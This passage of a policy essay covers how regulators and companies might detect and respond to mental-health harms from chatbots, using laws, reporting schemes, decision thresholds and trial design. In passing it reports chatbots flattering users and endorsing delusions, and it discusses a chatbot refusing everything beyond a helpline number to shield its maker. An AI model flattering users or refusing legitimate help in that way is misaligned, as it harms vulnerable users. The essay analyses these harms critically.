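This is the nearest equivalent to drug-safety reporting, but it has gaps. The code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The legal duty covers only models that the EU thinks pose a "systemic risk". A small companion app built on a weaker model could therefore be exempt, even if its users were more dependent than ChatGPT's.

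The high-risk rules also require companies to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Otherwise, a company might change a faulty system so quickly that investigators might never be able to reproduce the fault. A similar rule would suit general-purpose chatbots, provided that a company could fix the fault at once and keep a copy of the old version.

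### Rules that depend on what a product claims to do

Illinois and Nevada have banned AI products that claim to provide mental health treatment, while Utah allows them with restrictions, according to MarketBeat's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. In Illinois, licensed therapists can still use AI for tasks such as paperwork.

These bans mainly affect companies that say they offer therapy. The company behind the mental health chatbot Ash stopped serving Illinois and showed people there a message asking them to email their legislators. In the message, it complained that general chatbots remained unregulated and "free to cause harm", according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, because a depressed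 person in Illinois who can't use Ash can still discuss the same problems with a chatbot not designed for that purpose.

The FDA's authority has the same limitation. American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and regulators judge that intention largely from what the company says about the product. A product sold as a general assistant can therefore have millions of users who treat it as a therapist and still not be a medical device. Health Law Advisor's *Novel Lawsuits Allege AI Chatbots Encouraged Minors Suicides, Mental Health Trauma* says that generative AI products have generally been released without FDA review.

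In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The advisers mainly discussed products that would count as medical devices, such as a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. They considered what evidence a company should provide before approval and how it should monitor patients afterwards. Their advice could shape future therapy products, but it wouldn't bring general chatbots under FDA rules.

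A year later, the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported this on 20 November 2026 in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI chatbots and mental health. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots have an FDA designation that speeds up review, but GAO warns that the designation doesn't guarantee approval. It also reports experts' concerns that some safeguards may not work, and that it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot.

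GAO notes that companies cannot simply switch off sycophancy. They have to adjust several parts of a system, including its instructions and the rewards used in training. This makes California's ban on excessive flattery harder to follow and enforce than a two-hour limit, which is easy to measure.

Adam's Law will make the FDA's decisions more important. It requires companies to prevent chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless they are designed for that purpose and regulated as medical devices. No such chatbot has been authorised, so the exception probably doesn't apply to any at present.

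Britain has a similar gap. The MHRA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, covers software only if it has an intended medical purpose. The Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a private conversation with a chatbot that doesn't search the web could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would address messages that criminally encourage suicide, but a chatbot can reinforce a delusion for months without writing anything illegal.

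### The FTC asks companies what they know

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025, after a 3–0 vote, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to answer questions about their AI companions. The questions covered how the companies enforce their own rules, including age limits, and what they do with information from users' conversations. The *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply.

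These orders could reveal a great deal because companies must answer them. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short studies or from what companies choose to disclose. She suggests Congress could fund longer studies of users.

But the FTC does not seem to have published any findings from the answers. Its earlier study of social media and video companies started in December 2020 and led to a public report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029 and describe products that had mostly disappeared. The FTC could shorten the wait by first publishing a few basic facts, such as how many reports of self-harm each company received and how it decided what to investigate.

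### Could a drug-style reporting system work?

In letters to Congress in April 2026, the American Medical Association asked for clearer rules on chatbots. It recommended that chatbots disclose whether any human oversees them, and that Congress forbid them to pose as clinicians or to diagnose and treat mental illness. It also wanted the FTC to be able to penalise companies that aren't open enough. These measures would give users more information about a chatbot, but they wouldn't produce a count of suspected harms.

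One way to collect such reports would be to adapt Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports from patients and doctors about medicines and medical devices. A chatbot version could ask for the product, the date, how long the person had used it, earlier mental illness, drug use, sleep, and what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot. These details would help reviewers consider other explanations. If doctors routinely asked patients about chatbots, the scheme would also rely less on reports from people who had read about the problem or hired a lawyer.

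California's Attorney General must open a system for complaints about companion chatbots by January 2028. Adam's Law also requires companies to accept reports from third parties about risks to children, but it doesn't make them forward those reports to the state. The Attorney General might therefore receive far fewer complaints about a chatbot than its developer does.

Public reporting could easily produce more cases than staff can review. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one in a thousand of those led to a report, the system would receive 560 a week, or about 29,000 a year. At two hours each, reviewing them would take

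$$\frac{29{,}120 \times 2}{1{,}650} \approx 35$$

full-time staff, if each worked 1,650 hours a year. That is affordable for a national regulator, but it covers only one product and one kind of harm. Most reports would also be impossible to verify without the conversations.

Reports without user numbers would also mislead people. Suppose one chatbot has 100 reports and 50 million users, while another has 30 reports and 3 million users. The second has fewer reports but five times as many per user (10 per million against 2). Developers know how many people use their products and for how long, so regulators could require them to supply these figures. Even with these figures, confounding by indication could explain the difference.

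Researchers could also build a shared repository of anonymised cases, including conversations. They could then test old conversations on new models and see whether different companies had the same problem. Privacy is the main obstacle, because removing a name may not disguise someone whose delusion was unusual or whose death was in the news.

Anonymising cases also makes it harder to remove duplicates, because staff normally recognise duplicates from names, dates and places. A trusted body could keep those details separately and give researchers only a case number. It would still need permission from the user, or from the family if the user has died. A family that is suing may not want to share evidence before trial.

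### How lawsuits can encourage and discourage research

In a failure-to-warn case, the person suing argues that a company knew, or should have known, about a danger and didn't tell users. The risk of damages gives companies a reason to investigate complaints and act on them. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under Adam's Law, children who suffer actual harm will be able to sue over violations of many of the new protections, including the crisis protocol.

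A company's internal study can become the best evidence against it. When the FTC opened its inquiry, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak was concerned by reports that employees might have warned companies about weak protections for young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids*. A manager who reads that could decide to fix the protections or to stop employees from writing down such warnings.

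Under Adam's Law, the maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Knowing about a risk isn't the same as intending to break the law, but a study that managers read and ignored would help a prosecutor argue that the violation was intentional.

Some duties also begin only when a company knows of a threat or harm. For example, the duty to preserve a child's conversations starts after the company alerts a parent to an imminent threat or learns of a death or serious self-harm. A company that avoids looking for such cases will find fewer of them. But ignorance is a poor defence in many lawsuits, because the "should have known" standard covers dangers that a careful company would have found.

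Lawsuits can also push companies towards different kinds of caution. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT did too little to protect him. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another case, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke Californian law by advising him about treatment. A company worried about both kinds of claim could have its chatbot give a helpline number and refuse to say anything else, which might protect the company better than the user.

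American health law gives some legal protection to manufacturers and hospitals that report possible harm. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer's report of a suspected injury from a medical device is not necessarily an admission that the device caused it. Another law keeps a hospital's analysis of its own mistakes out of most lawsuits if the hospital sends it to an approved safety organisation, but the patient's medical records remain available to the court.

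Legislators could treat chatbots the same way, protecting a company's analysis but not the conversations it analysed. Families would object that this hides the clearest evidence of what managers knew, and some of the public record on ChatGPT comes from leaked or disclosed internal discussions. A narrower version would protect only analyses that a company sends to a regulator by a fixed deadline, so that companies couldn't use the protection to hide bad results.

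### Does any law match the response to the evidence?

None of these laws specifies how much evidence of harm should lead a company to warn users, change a chatbot or withdraw it. Their requirements mostly depend on other conditions.

| Rule | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Adam's Law | A company finds a credible and imminent threat to a child | Alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
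| Adam's Law | A user is under 18, or the company hasn't checked | Limit time, memory and notifications |
| Adam's Law | A company's own assessment finds a risk to children | Take reasonable measures to reduce it |
| EU code | A company reasonably suspects that its model led to serious mental harm | Report within 15 days |
| Illinois and Nevada | A product claims to treat mental illness | Don't offer it |

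One provision of Adam's Law ties closer scrutiny to stronger evidence of risk. After a chatbot's first audit, if the company's own assessment shows that a major update increases the risk to children, an independent auditor must examine the chatbot before the update is released. But because the company does the assessment, it can avoid the audit by being lenient. The assessment could also miss a risk, just as OpenAI's tests of its April update looked good even though the update made the chatbot flatter users.

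Drug law doesn't set a number of cases at which a drug must be withdrawn either, and such a number would be hard to choose. European drug regulators rely on judgement, but a named committee has to make a recommendation by a deadline. The EU code sets deadlines for companies to report a chatbot's harms but sets no deadline for anyone to decide what to do about them.

The new laws also don't require anyone to find out whether children are better off. Auditors in California must describe how a company tested its safeguards, and companies must check that children and parents can find and use the safety features. Neither task would show whether a two-hour limit reduces self-harm or leads teenagers to switch to a less careful competitor.

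If companies apply the limits only in California, researchers could still learn what effect they have by comparing teenagers' sleep, hospital visits for self-harm and use of other chatbots there and in similar states before and after July 2027. They would need to start collecting data now. If companies apply the limits nationwide to avoid running two versions, researchers will have no states without the limits to compare, and will be left with the kind of before-and-after study that failed to settle the argument over antidepressants.

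## How much evidence should be enough to act?

How much evidence a company needs depends on what it plans to do. A 15% chance that a chatbot is causing crises can be enough to justify training it to flatter users less, but too little to justify banning emotional conversations. Safeguards can hurt people too, so a company should be more confident that a harm is real before it uses a safeguard that could do a lot of damage.

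### Each measure has its own threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if so, and *C* the harm that the measure would cause either way. On average the measure prevents *pH*, so it does more good than harm when

$$pH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the American doctors Pauker and Kassirer, sets out a rule of this kind for treating patients. The rule uses two thresholds for how likely the doctor thinks a disease is. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and order a test first in between.

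In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has ten million users, and the suspected harm, if real, causes 200 extra crises a month. The company can choose a strong measure, such as refusing all emotional conversations, or a mild one, such as training the model to flatter less.

| | Strong measure | Mild measure |
|---|---|---|
| Crises prevented each month if the harm is real | 100 | 40 |
| Crises caused each month either way | 30 | 2 |
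| Threshold (*C*/*H*) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average net gain each month if *p* = 0.15 | −15 | +4 |

If *p* is 0.15, only the mild measure is worth using. It prevents 6 crises a month on average and causes 2, while the strong one prevents 15 and causes 30. The evidence is the same in both cases, so whether a signal is strong enough depends on which measure the company is considering.

The ratio *C*/*H* compares a measure with doing nothing. If a mild measure is available, a strong one has to be better than that too. The strong measure causes 28 more crises a month than the mild one and, if the harm is real, prevents 60 more, so it is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 28/60, or about 0.47.

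Companies rarely know *C* or *H* either. If the mild measure prevented only 10 crises instead of 40, its threshold would rise to 0.20, so the company shouldn't use it at a *p* of 0.15. Learning how well a safeguard works can therefore change the decision as much as learning whether the harm is real.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to drug approval. A trial usually has to produce a result that would occur by luck no more than 2.5% of the time if the drug didn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which cut-off would do patients the least harm, counting both those who take a useless drug with side effects and those who miss out on an effective one. In a later version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best cut-off at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Patients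 with advanced pancreatic cancer have little to lose by trying a drug that may not work, because only about 1% of them survive for five years.

These percentages are not values of *p*, because a 2.5% cut-off limits how often a useless drug passes the test, not the probability that a drug that has passed is useless. The calculation also relied on national data about how much harm each disease causes. Nobody has comparable data on the harm that chatbot safeguards cause, so a company could not credibly claim to have calculated its threshold to the nearest percentage point.

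### What is it worth to find out?

In the example, the company gains 4 crises a month on average by using the mild measure. If it knew the truth, it could do better. It would use the strong measure if the harm were real, for a net gain of 70, and do nothing otherwise. There is a 15% chance that the harm is real, so knowing would be worth

$$0.15 \times 70 - 4 = 6.5$$

crises a month. This is the value of perfect information, and no real study provides that much. Suppose a study detects a real harm 80% of the time and reports a harm that doesn't exist 5% of the time. A positive result would raise *p* from 0.15 to about 0.74, enough for the strong measure. A negative result would lower it to about 0.04, and the company should then drop even the mild measure. On average the study would be worth about 3.1 crises a month, roughly half as much as certainty.

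A study is worth nothing if neither result would change what the company does. If *p* started at 0.002, a positive result would raise it only to about 0.03, still below the threshold for the mild measure. If *p* started at 0.95, a negative result would lower it only to 0.80, and the company should still use the strong measure.

A study also has to finish while people still use the model. If the study takes six months and the model stays in use for two years, the company can use the results for 18 months. If the company replaces the model after six months, the results may be of little use unless the next model has the same fault.

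The company can use the mild measure while the study runs. For each month it waits to do so, an average of 4 crises occur that the measure would have prevented.

### How large would a study have to be?

Suppose that 100 in every million users have a crisis each month anyway, and that the chatbot's fault raises this to 120. That matches the example, because 20 extra crises per million users is 200 among ten million. Researchers could randomly give some users the current chatbot and others a version without the fault. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need

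$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\right]}{(r_1-r_2)^2} \approx 4.3 \text{ million users}$$

where *r*₁ is 0.00012 and *r*₂ is 0.0001. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The study would need so many people because crises are rare. Even with 4.3 million users in each group, it would be comparing about 518 crises with 432.

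Showing that a partial safeguard works is even harder. If the harm is real, the strong measure reduces crises by 7 per million users, after subtracting those it causes. Detecting that reduction would take about 37 million users per group for a month, which equals about seven and a half months of data from the company's ten million users. The mild measure reduces crises by only 3.8 per million and would take more than two years to test.

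Few organisations could run such studies. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, so OpenAI could run the 4.3-million-user comparison with less than 1% of them. A companion app with 500,000 users would need about 17 months, during which it would probably change its model several times. University researchers would need a company's help.

Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that a trial should be larger when more people will be affected by its result, so a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000. By that reasoning, the companies best able to run very large studies also have the most reason to run them.

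Even OpenAI would have trouble counting crises, because many users who end up in hospital never tell the chatbot. If the researchers could find only half the crises in each group, they would need twice as many users. They would probably have to link accounts to medical records, which would require users' permission and strict privacy protection.

Measuring what the chatbot does takes less data than measuring harm to users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detecting narrowly defined behaviours that could lead to psychological harm, then tracking them across conversations. A growing number of flattering replies may be harmful even if a single one is not. To distinguish a chatbot that endorses delusions in 12% of relevant conversations from one that does so in 10%, researchers would need only about 3,800 conversations from each. This kind of test can show whether a safeguard improved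 the chatbot's replies, but not whether it protected anyone, since better replies might not prevent any crises.

### Can a company leave some users without a safeguard?

A randomised trial of a safeguard deliberately leaves some people without it. Montazerhodjat and Lo raise the same ethical problem with drug trials, where splitting participants evenly between two groups can leave at least half of them on an ineffective treatment.

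In the invented example, withholding the mild measure from half of the users for a month leads to 2 more crises on average, or 19 if the harm is real. That is a serious objection to withholding it, but giving the measure to everyone is also an experiment. The measure might hurt people, and without a comparison group the company might never find out.

Randomly choosing which users get a safeguard is easier to defend when informed people disagree about whether it helps. It would be wrong to withhold a fix for a fault that tests can reproduce, such as giving dangerous answers to suicidal users. Every user in the trial should still get the ordinary crisis referral. An outside ethics board could enforce these limits, as in medical research, and decide how to tell users about the trial.

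A staggered rollout avoids withholding a safeguard from anyone permanently. Suppose the company randomly divides its ten million users into five equal groups and gives the safeguard to one more group each month. Two million users have it in the first month, eight million have it by the fourth, and everyone has it in the fifth. Comparing users within each of the first four months would provide about 80% as much information as splitting users evenly for the same four months.

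A staggered rollout has to give users the safeguard in random order. If the company started with the users it was most worried about, the safeguard might appear to cause crises. The comparison also ends once everyone has the safeguard, so it could miss slow effects, such as users gradually moving to a riskier chatbot.

Christine Lu, who has led several studies of the antidepressant warning, says in an abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that randomised trials of government policies are rarely possible. Researchers therefore often rely on before-and-after studies.

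### Checking the results as they arrive

A company shouldn't have to wait until the end of a trial to discover that a safeguard is hurting people. But checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the safeguard has no effect, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while ten evenly spaced tests at that level on growing data have about a 19% chance of at least one.

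Sequential testing limits false alarms from repeated checks by setting a stricter standard for each one. If the company requires a result at roughly the 1% level each time, the chance of a false alarm over all ten checks stays at about 5%. Researchers set these standards, called stopping boundaries, before the trial begins. They can set a lower boundary for harm than for benefit, so that weaker evidence is enough to stop a safeguard that seems to be hurting people.

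Lu, Penfold and colleagues (2018), in *Near real-time surveillance for consequences of health policies using sequential analysis*, tried a sequential test on the antidepressant warnings. They analyzed records from 11 American health systems for 2000 to 2010 as if the data were arriving in real time. At each check, they compared the number of drug poisonings and suicides with the expected number.

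The test they used measures how much better a raised rate explains the data than the expected rate does. In its usual form for counts, with *O* events observed and *E* expected, this likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{O}{E}\right)^{O} e^{-(O-E)}$$

whenever *O* is larger than *E*. If researchers expect 100 events and observe 120, the ratio is about 6.5. If the same 20% excess continues until they have observed 240 events and expected 200, it rises to about 43. The test raises an alarm when the ratio crosses the boundary.

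Lu and colleagues found signals of increased suicidal behaviour among adolescents and young adults within five to seven quarters of the warnings. That is much sooner than the decade it took to publish their main study of the same question, but still longer than many chatbot models stay in use.

The test also found signals of increased suicide deaths in these age groups, although the team's 2014 study had found no change in completed suicides. An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate further, as Lu and colleagues say. *Counter-Point* (2018), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, says that sequential analysis should not serve as causal evidence.

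The result depends on how many events were expected, and researchers still disagree about what would have happened without the antidepressant warnings. A company that randomises has a big advantage because it can observe a comparison group instead of projecting an old trend. Randomisation would help it establish what caused the harm, and sequential testing would mostly solve the problem of false alarms from checking the data too often.

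### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution think a serious enough threat can justify action before anyone has proved it. The best-known version of this view comes from the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

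In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel defends this idea and makes it more precise. A precautionary rule has to specify how much evidence it requires, how bad the possible harm must be and what precaution should follow. Steel thinks these should vary with the case but must not let scientific uncertainty become a reason for endless delay.

The argument is appealing when the possible harm is suicide, because death is irreversible and a company can later restore a feature it removed by mistake.

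In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of precaution "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks as well as preventing them, so a rule against taking risks forbids both acting and doing nothing. He thinks such a rule seems helpful only because people concentrate on one danger and forget the others. But he accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation.

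The objection applies to chatbots. A rule to remove any feature that might contribute to a suicide could require a company to end users' relationships with companion chatbots, but also forbid it from doing so, because a user grieving the loss might be at risk.

Steel replies that precautions must meet a requirement he calls consistency, meaning that the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, a company should choose the least burdensome. Shutting down an AI companion overnight would probably fail the consistency test, because researchers have documented distress after such changes. Training the model to stop endorsing delusions would be more likely to pass.

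A safeguard can pass a consistent standard, though, simply because nobody has looked for its harms. Companies know little about what happens to users who receive a helpline number, and that ignorance would count in favour of giving the number out. Supporters of precaution should therefore want studies of safeguards as much as critics of precaution do.

Irreversible harm also complicates the choice. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent such harm later, when regulators don't yet know how likely or how large it is. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying extra to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

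For a feature that a company hasn't released, keeping the status quo means delaying the launch. For a companion that people have used for years, it could mean leaving the product alone, even if it is causing the harm. If a restriction drives an isolated user to suicide, that death is just as irreversible as one the chatbot caused. Reversibility is a better guide to choosing between measures. A company that hides a companion's romantic mode can restore it later only if it has kept the old model and the chat histories.

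### The case for evidence first

Those who want evidence before acting point out that an untested safeguard is also an intervention. They argue that a company shouldn't impose a conversation limit on millions of teenagers just because it sounds helpful, any more than it should release a drug for that reason. They can cite the FDA's warnings about antidepressants for young people. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* found no evidence that these had improved patient monitoring.

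Research on social media shows how easily experts can make uncertain evidence sound settled. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent American reports on adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Their recommendations differed too. The US Surgeon General's office wanted policies to further limit children's access to social media. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence may fail or cause unintended harm. But their argument is about how experts summarise research,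 and it doesn't show that governments should always wait.

The main difficulty with waiting is that the evidence may never arrive. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University describe a cycle in which technology companies underfund safety research and obstruct access to data, then cite the lack of evidence when governments propose to act. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias want researchers to start testing safeguards while still investigating the harm. Under their "minimum viable evidence" system, a panel would decide how much evidence is enough to begin testing.

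Someone who wants evidence before acting could accept most of this, because it lowers the standard of evidence only for testing a safeguard, not for imposing it on everyone. The remaining disagreement would mainly be about what a company should do for users outside the test.

Nobody knows the value of *p* for most chatbot harms, but a company can often decide without it. Suppose independent experts give estimates from 0.08 to 0.40. In the invented example, they should all choose the mild measure, because it is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.05 and better than the strong measure when *p* is below 0.47. More research might narrow the range, but it would change the decision only if it moved some estimates outside those limits. If the estimates ran from 0.01 to 0.70, the experts would disagree about what to do, and a study would be much more valuable.

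### The case for acting in steps

A staged response begins with cheap, reversible measures and moves to stronger ones as the evidence grows. Public health agencies use similar reasoning when they prepare for outbreaks that may not come. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* recommends accepting more false alarms for inexpensive steps, such as checking that laboratories are ready, than for moving large numbers of staff and supplies.

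*A binary prototype for time-series surveillance and intervention*, a mathematical study of when to respond to warning signs, considers problems that grow over time. Too low a threshold for acting leads to frequent interventions that are more burdensome than the small problems they fix, while too high a threshold may delay intervention until the problem has grown so much that intervening achieves little. AI-associated delusions may grow in this way over months of conversation, which is a reason to use mild measures early.

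But if the harm turns out to be real, starting with a mild measure prevents less of it. In the example, the strong measure would then prevent a net 70 crises a month and the mild one only 38, a difference of 32 for each month the company stays on the mild measure. Without a deadline for deciding whether to go further, a company could also stay on the first step indefinitely, announcing one small improvement after another.

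A company that sets its own threshold can also raise it without anyone noticing. Suppose managers privately treat the revenue they would lose from the mild measure as equal to 10 crises a month. *C* would then be 12 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.30, and the company would do nothing at a *p* of 0.15. Revenue is relevant, since a bankrupt company can't help its users, but outsiders should be able to see how much weight it received.

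The rule also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. A strong restriction might protect people with psychosis while hurting isolated teenagers, and the teenagers could reasonably object to being harmed for somebody else's safety. One response is to give more weight to harms that a safeguard causes. If the company counted them double, the thresholds in the example would rise to 0.60 for the strong measure and 0.10 for the mild one, so the mild measure would still be worth using at 0.15. A death should also count for more than a crisis from which someone recovers, though people will disagree about how much more.

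Those are value judgements, so a company shouldn't make them alone. Orben and Matias suggest panels of affected communities, members of the public or experts who can make rapid assessments. They also propose requiring less evidence to start testing a safeguard if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. This would remove a reason for secrecy, provided the lower standard applied only to testing. If it also applied to restrictions on everyone, users could suffer for the company's behaviour. *Engagement-Optimized Care* calls for public funding of outside evaluations and independent researchers' access to conversation data, without which any panel would mostly be guessing.

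Acting in steps is the best candidate for a general policy, because developers can act early without assuming that every safeguard is harmless. But it should become the general policy only if someone outside the company can force the developer to take the next step.

### A protocol to agree on in advance

A company and an outside panel could write the plan before the next signal appears. The version below uses the thresholds from the invented example. The number of reports and the deadlines are suggestions. A real plan would need its own estimates for each measure.

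| Stage | Trigger | Action | Review | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Three similar reports of serious harm in 30 days, or one supported by a full conversation | Save a copy of the model, replay the conversations on the current version and send the results to the panel | After 14 days | The panel puts *p* below 0.05 |
| Mild measure | The panel puts *p* above 0.05 | Introduce the measure to groups of users in random order | After 90 days | *p* falls below 0.05, or the measure crosses its stopping boundary for harm |
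| Strong measure | The panel puts *p* above 0.47 | Restrict the feature, with notice for users and help for those in distress | Every 30 days | *p* falls below 0.47, or the measure crosses its stopping boundary for harm |

The company should skip these stages for faults that a test can reproduce. If the chatbot gives dangerous instructions whenever someone types a certain message, the company knows the fault exists and should fix it that day.

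The plan should name the outcomes as precisely as the triggers. Mengesha and colleagues show how with a question that specifies whose conversations to count, over what period, and which responses count as bad. Two teams could count and compare the number of American users' conversations per year in which a chatbot fails to discourage self-harm, but they could interpret "Are users safer?" in different ways.

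The plan should include at least three kinds of outcome: what the chatbot does, what happens to users, and what harm the safeguard causes. It should report results separately for the people at greatest risk. Spielmans and colleagues quote Robert Gibbons, whose 2007 paper linked falling prescriptions to youth suicide, as saying later that "the real question" was whether the most severely ill children were getting treatment. An average across all chatbot users could similarly hide a failure to help those at greatest risk.

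With ten million users, it would take over two years to show that the mild measure had prevented crises, so ninety days would be too short. The first review could show whether the chatbot's behaviour had changed and whether the safeguard was causing any large harm. The panel would then use those findings and any new research to revise its estimate of *p*. Several companies could measure the effect on crises sooner by combining their data, if they tested similar safeguards and used the same definitions.

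Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if a review is inconclusive. There was no such plan for the antidepressant warning, and Khan and his co-authors now argue in the Cato Institute's magazine that the only way to learn the warning's effect is to remove it and see what changes. A mild measure could stay in place by default, because it does little damage if the signal is false. A strong one should lapse unless the panel votes to renew it, because in the example it would cause 30 crises a month with no benefit if the harm weren't real.

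That default would give a company a reason to withhold the data the panel needs for renewal. The panel could respond by extending the restriction, but that would burden users too. A fine that grew until the company handed over the data would be fairer to users, though only a regulator could impose it.
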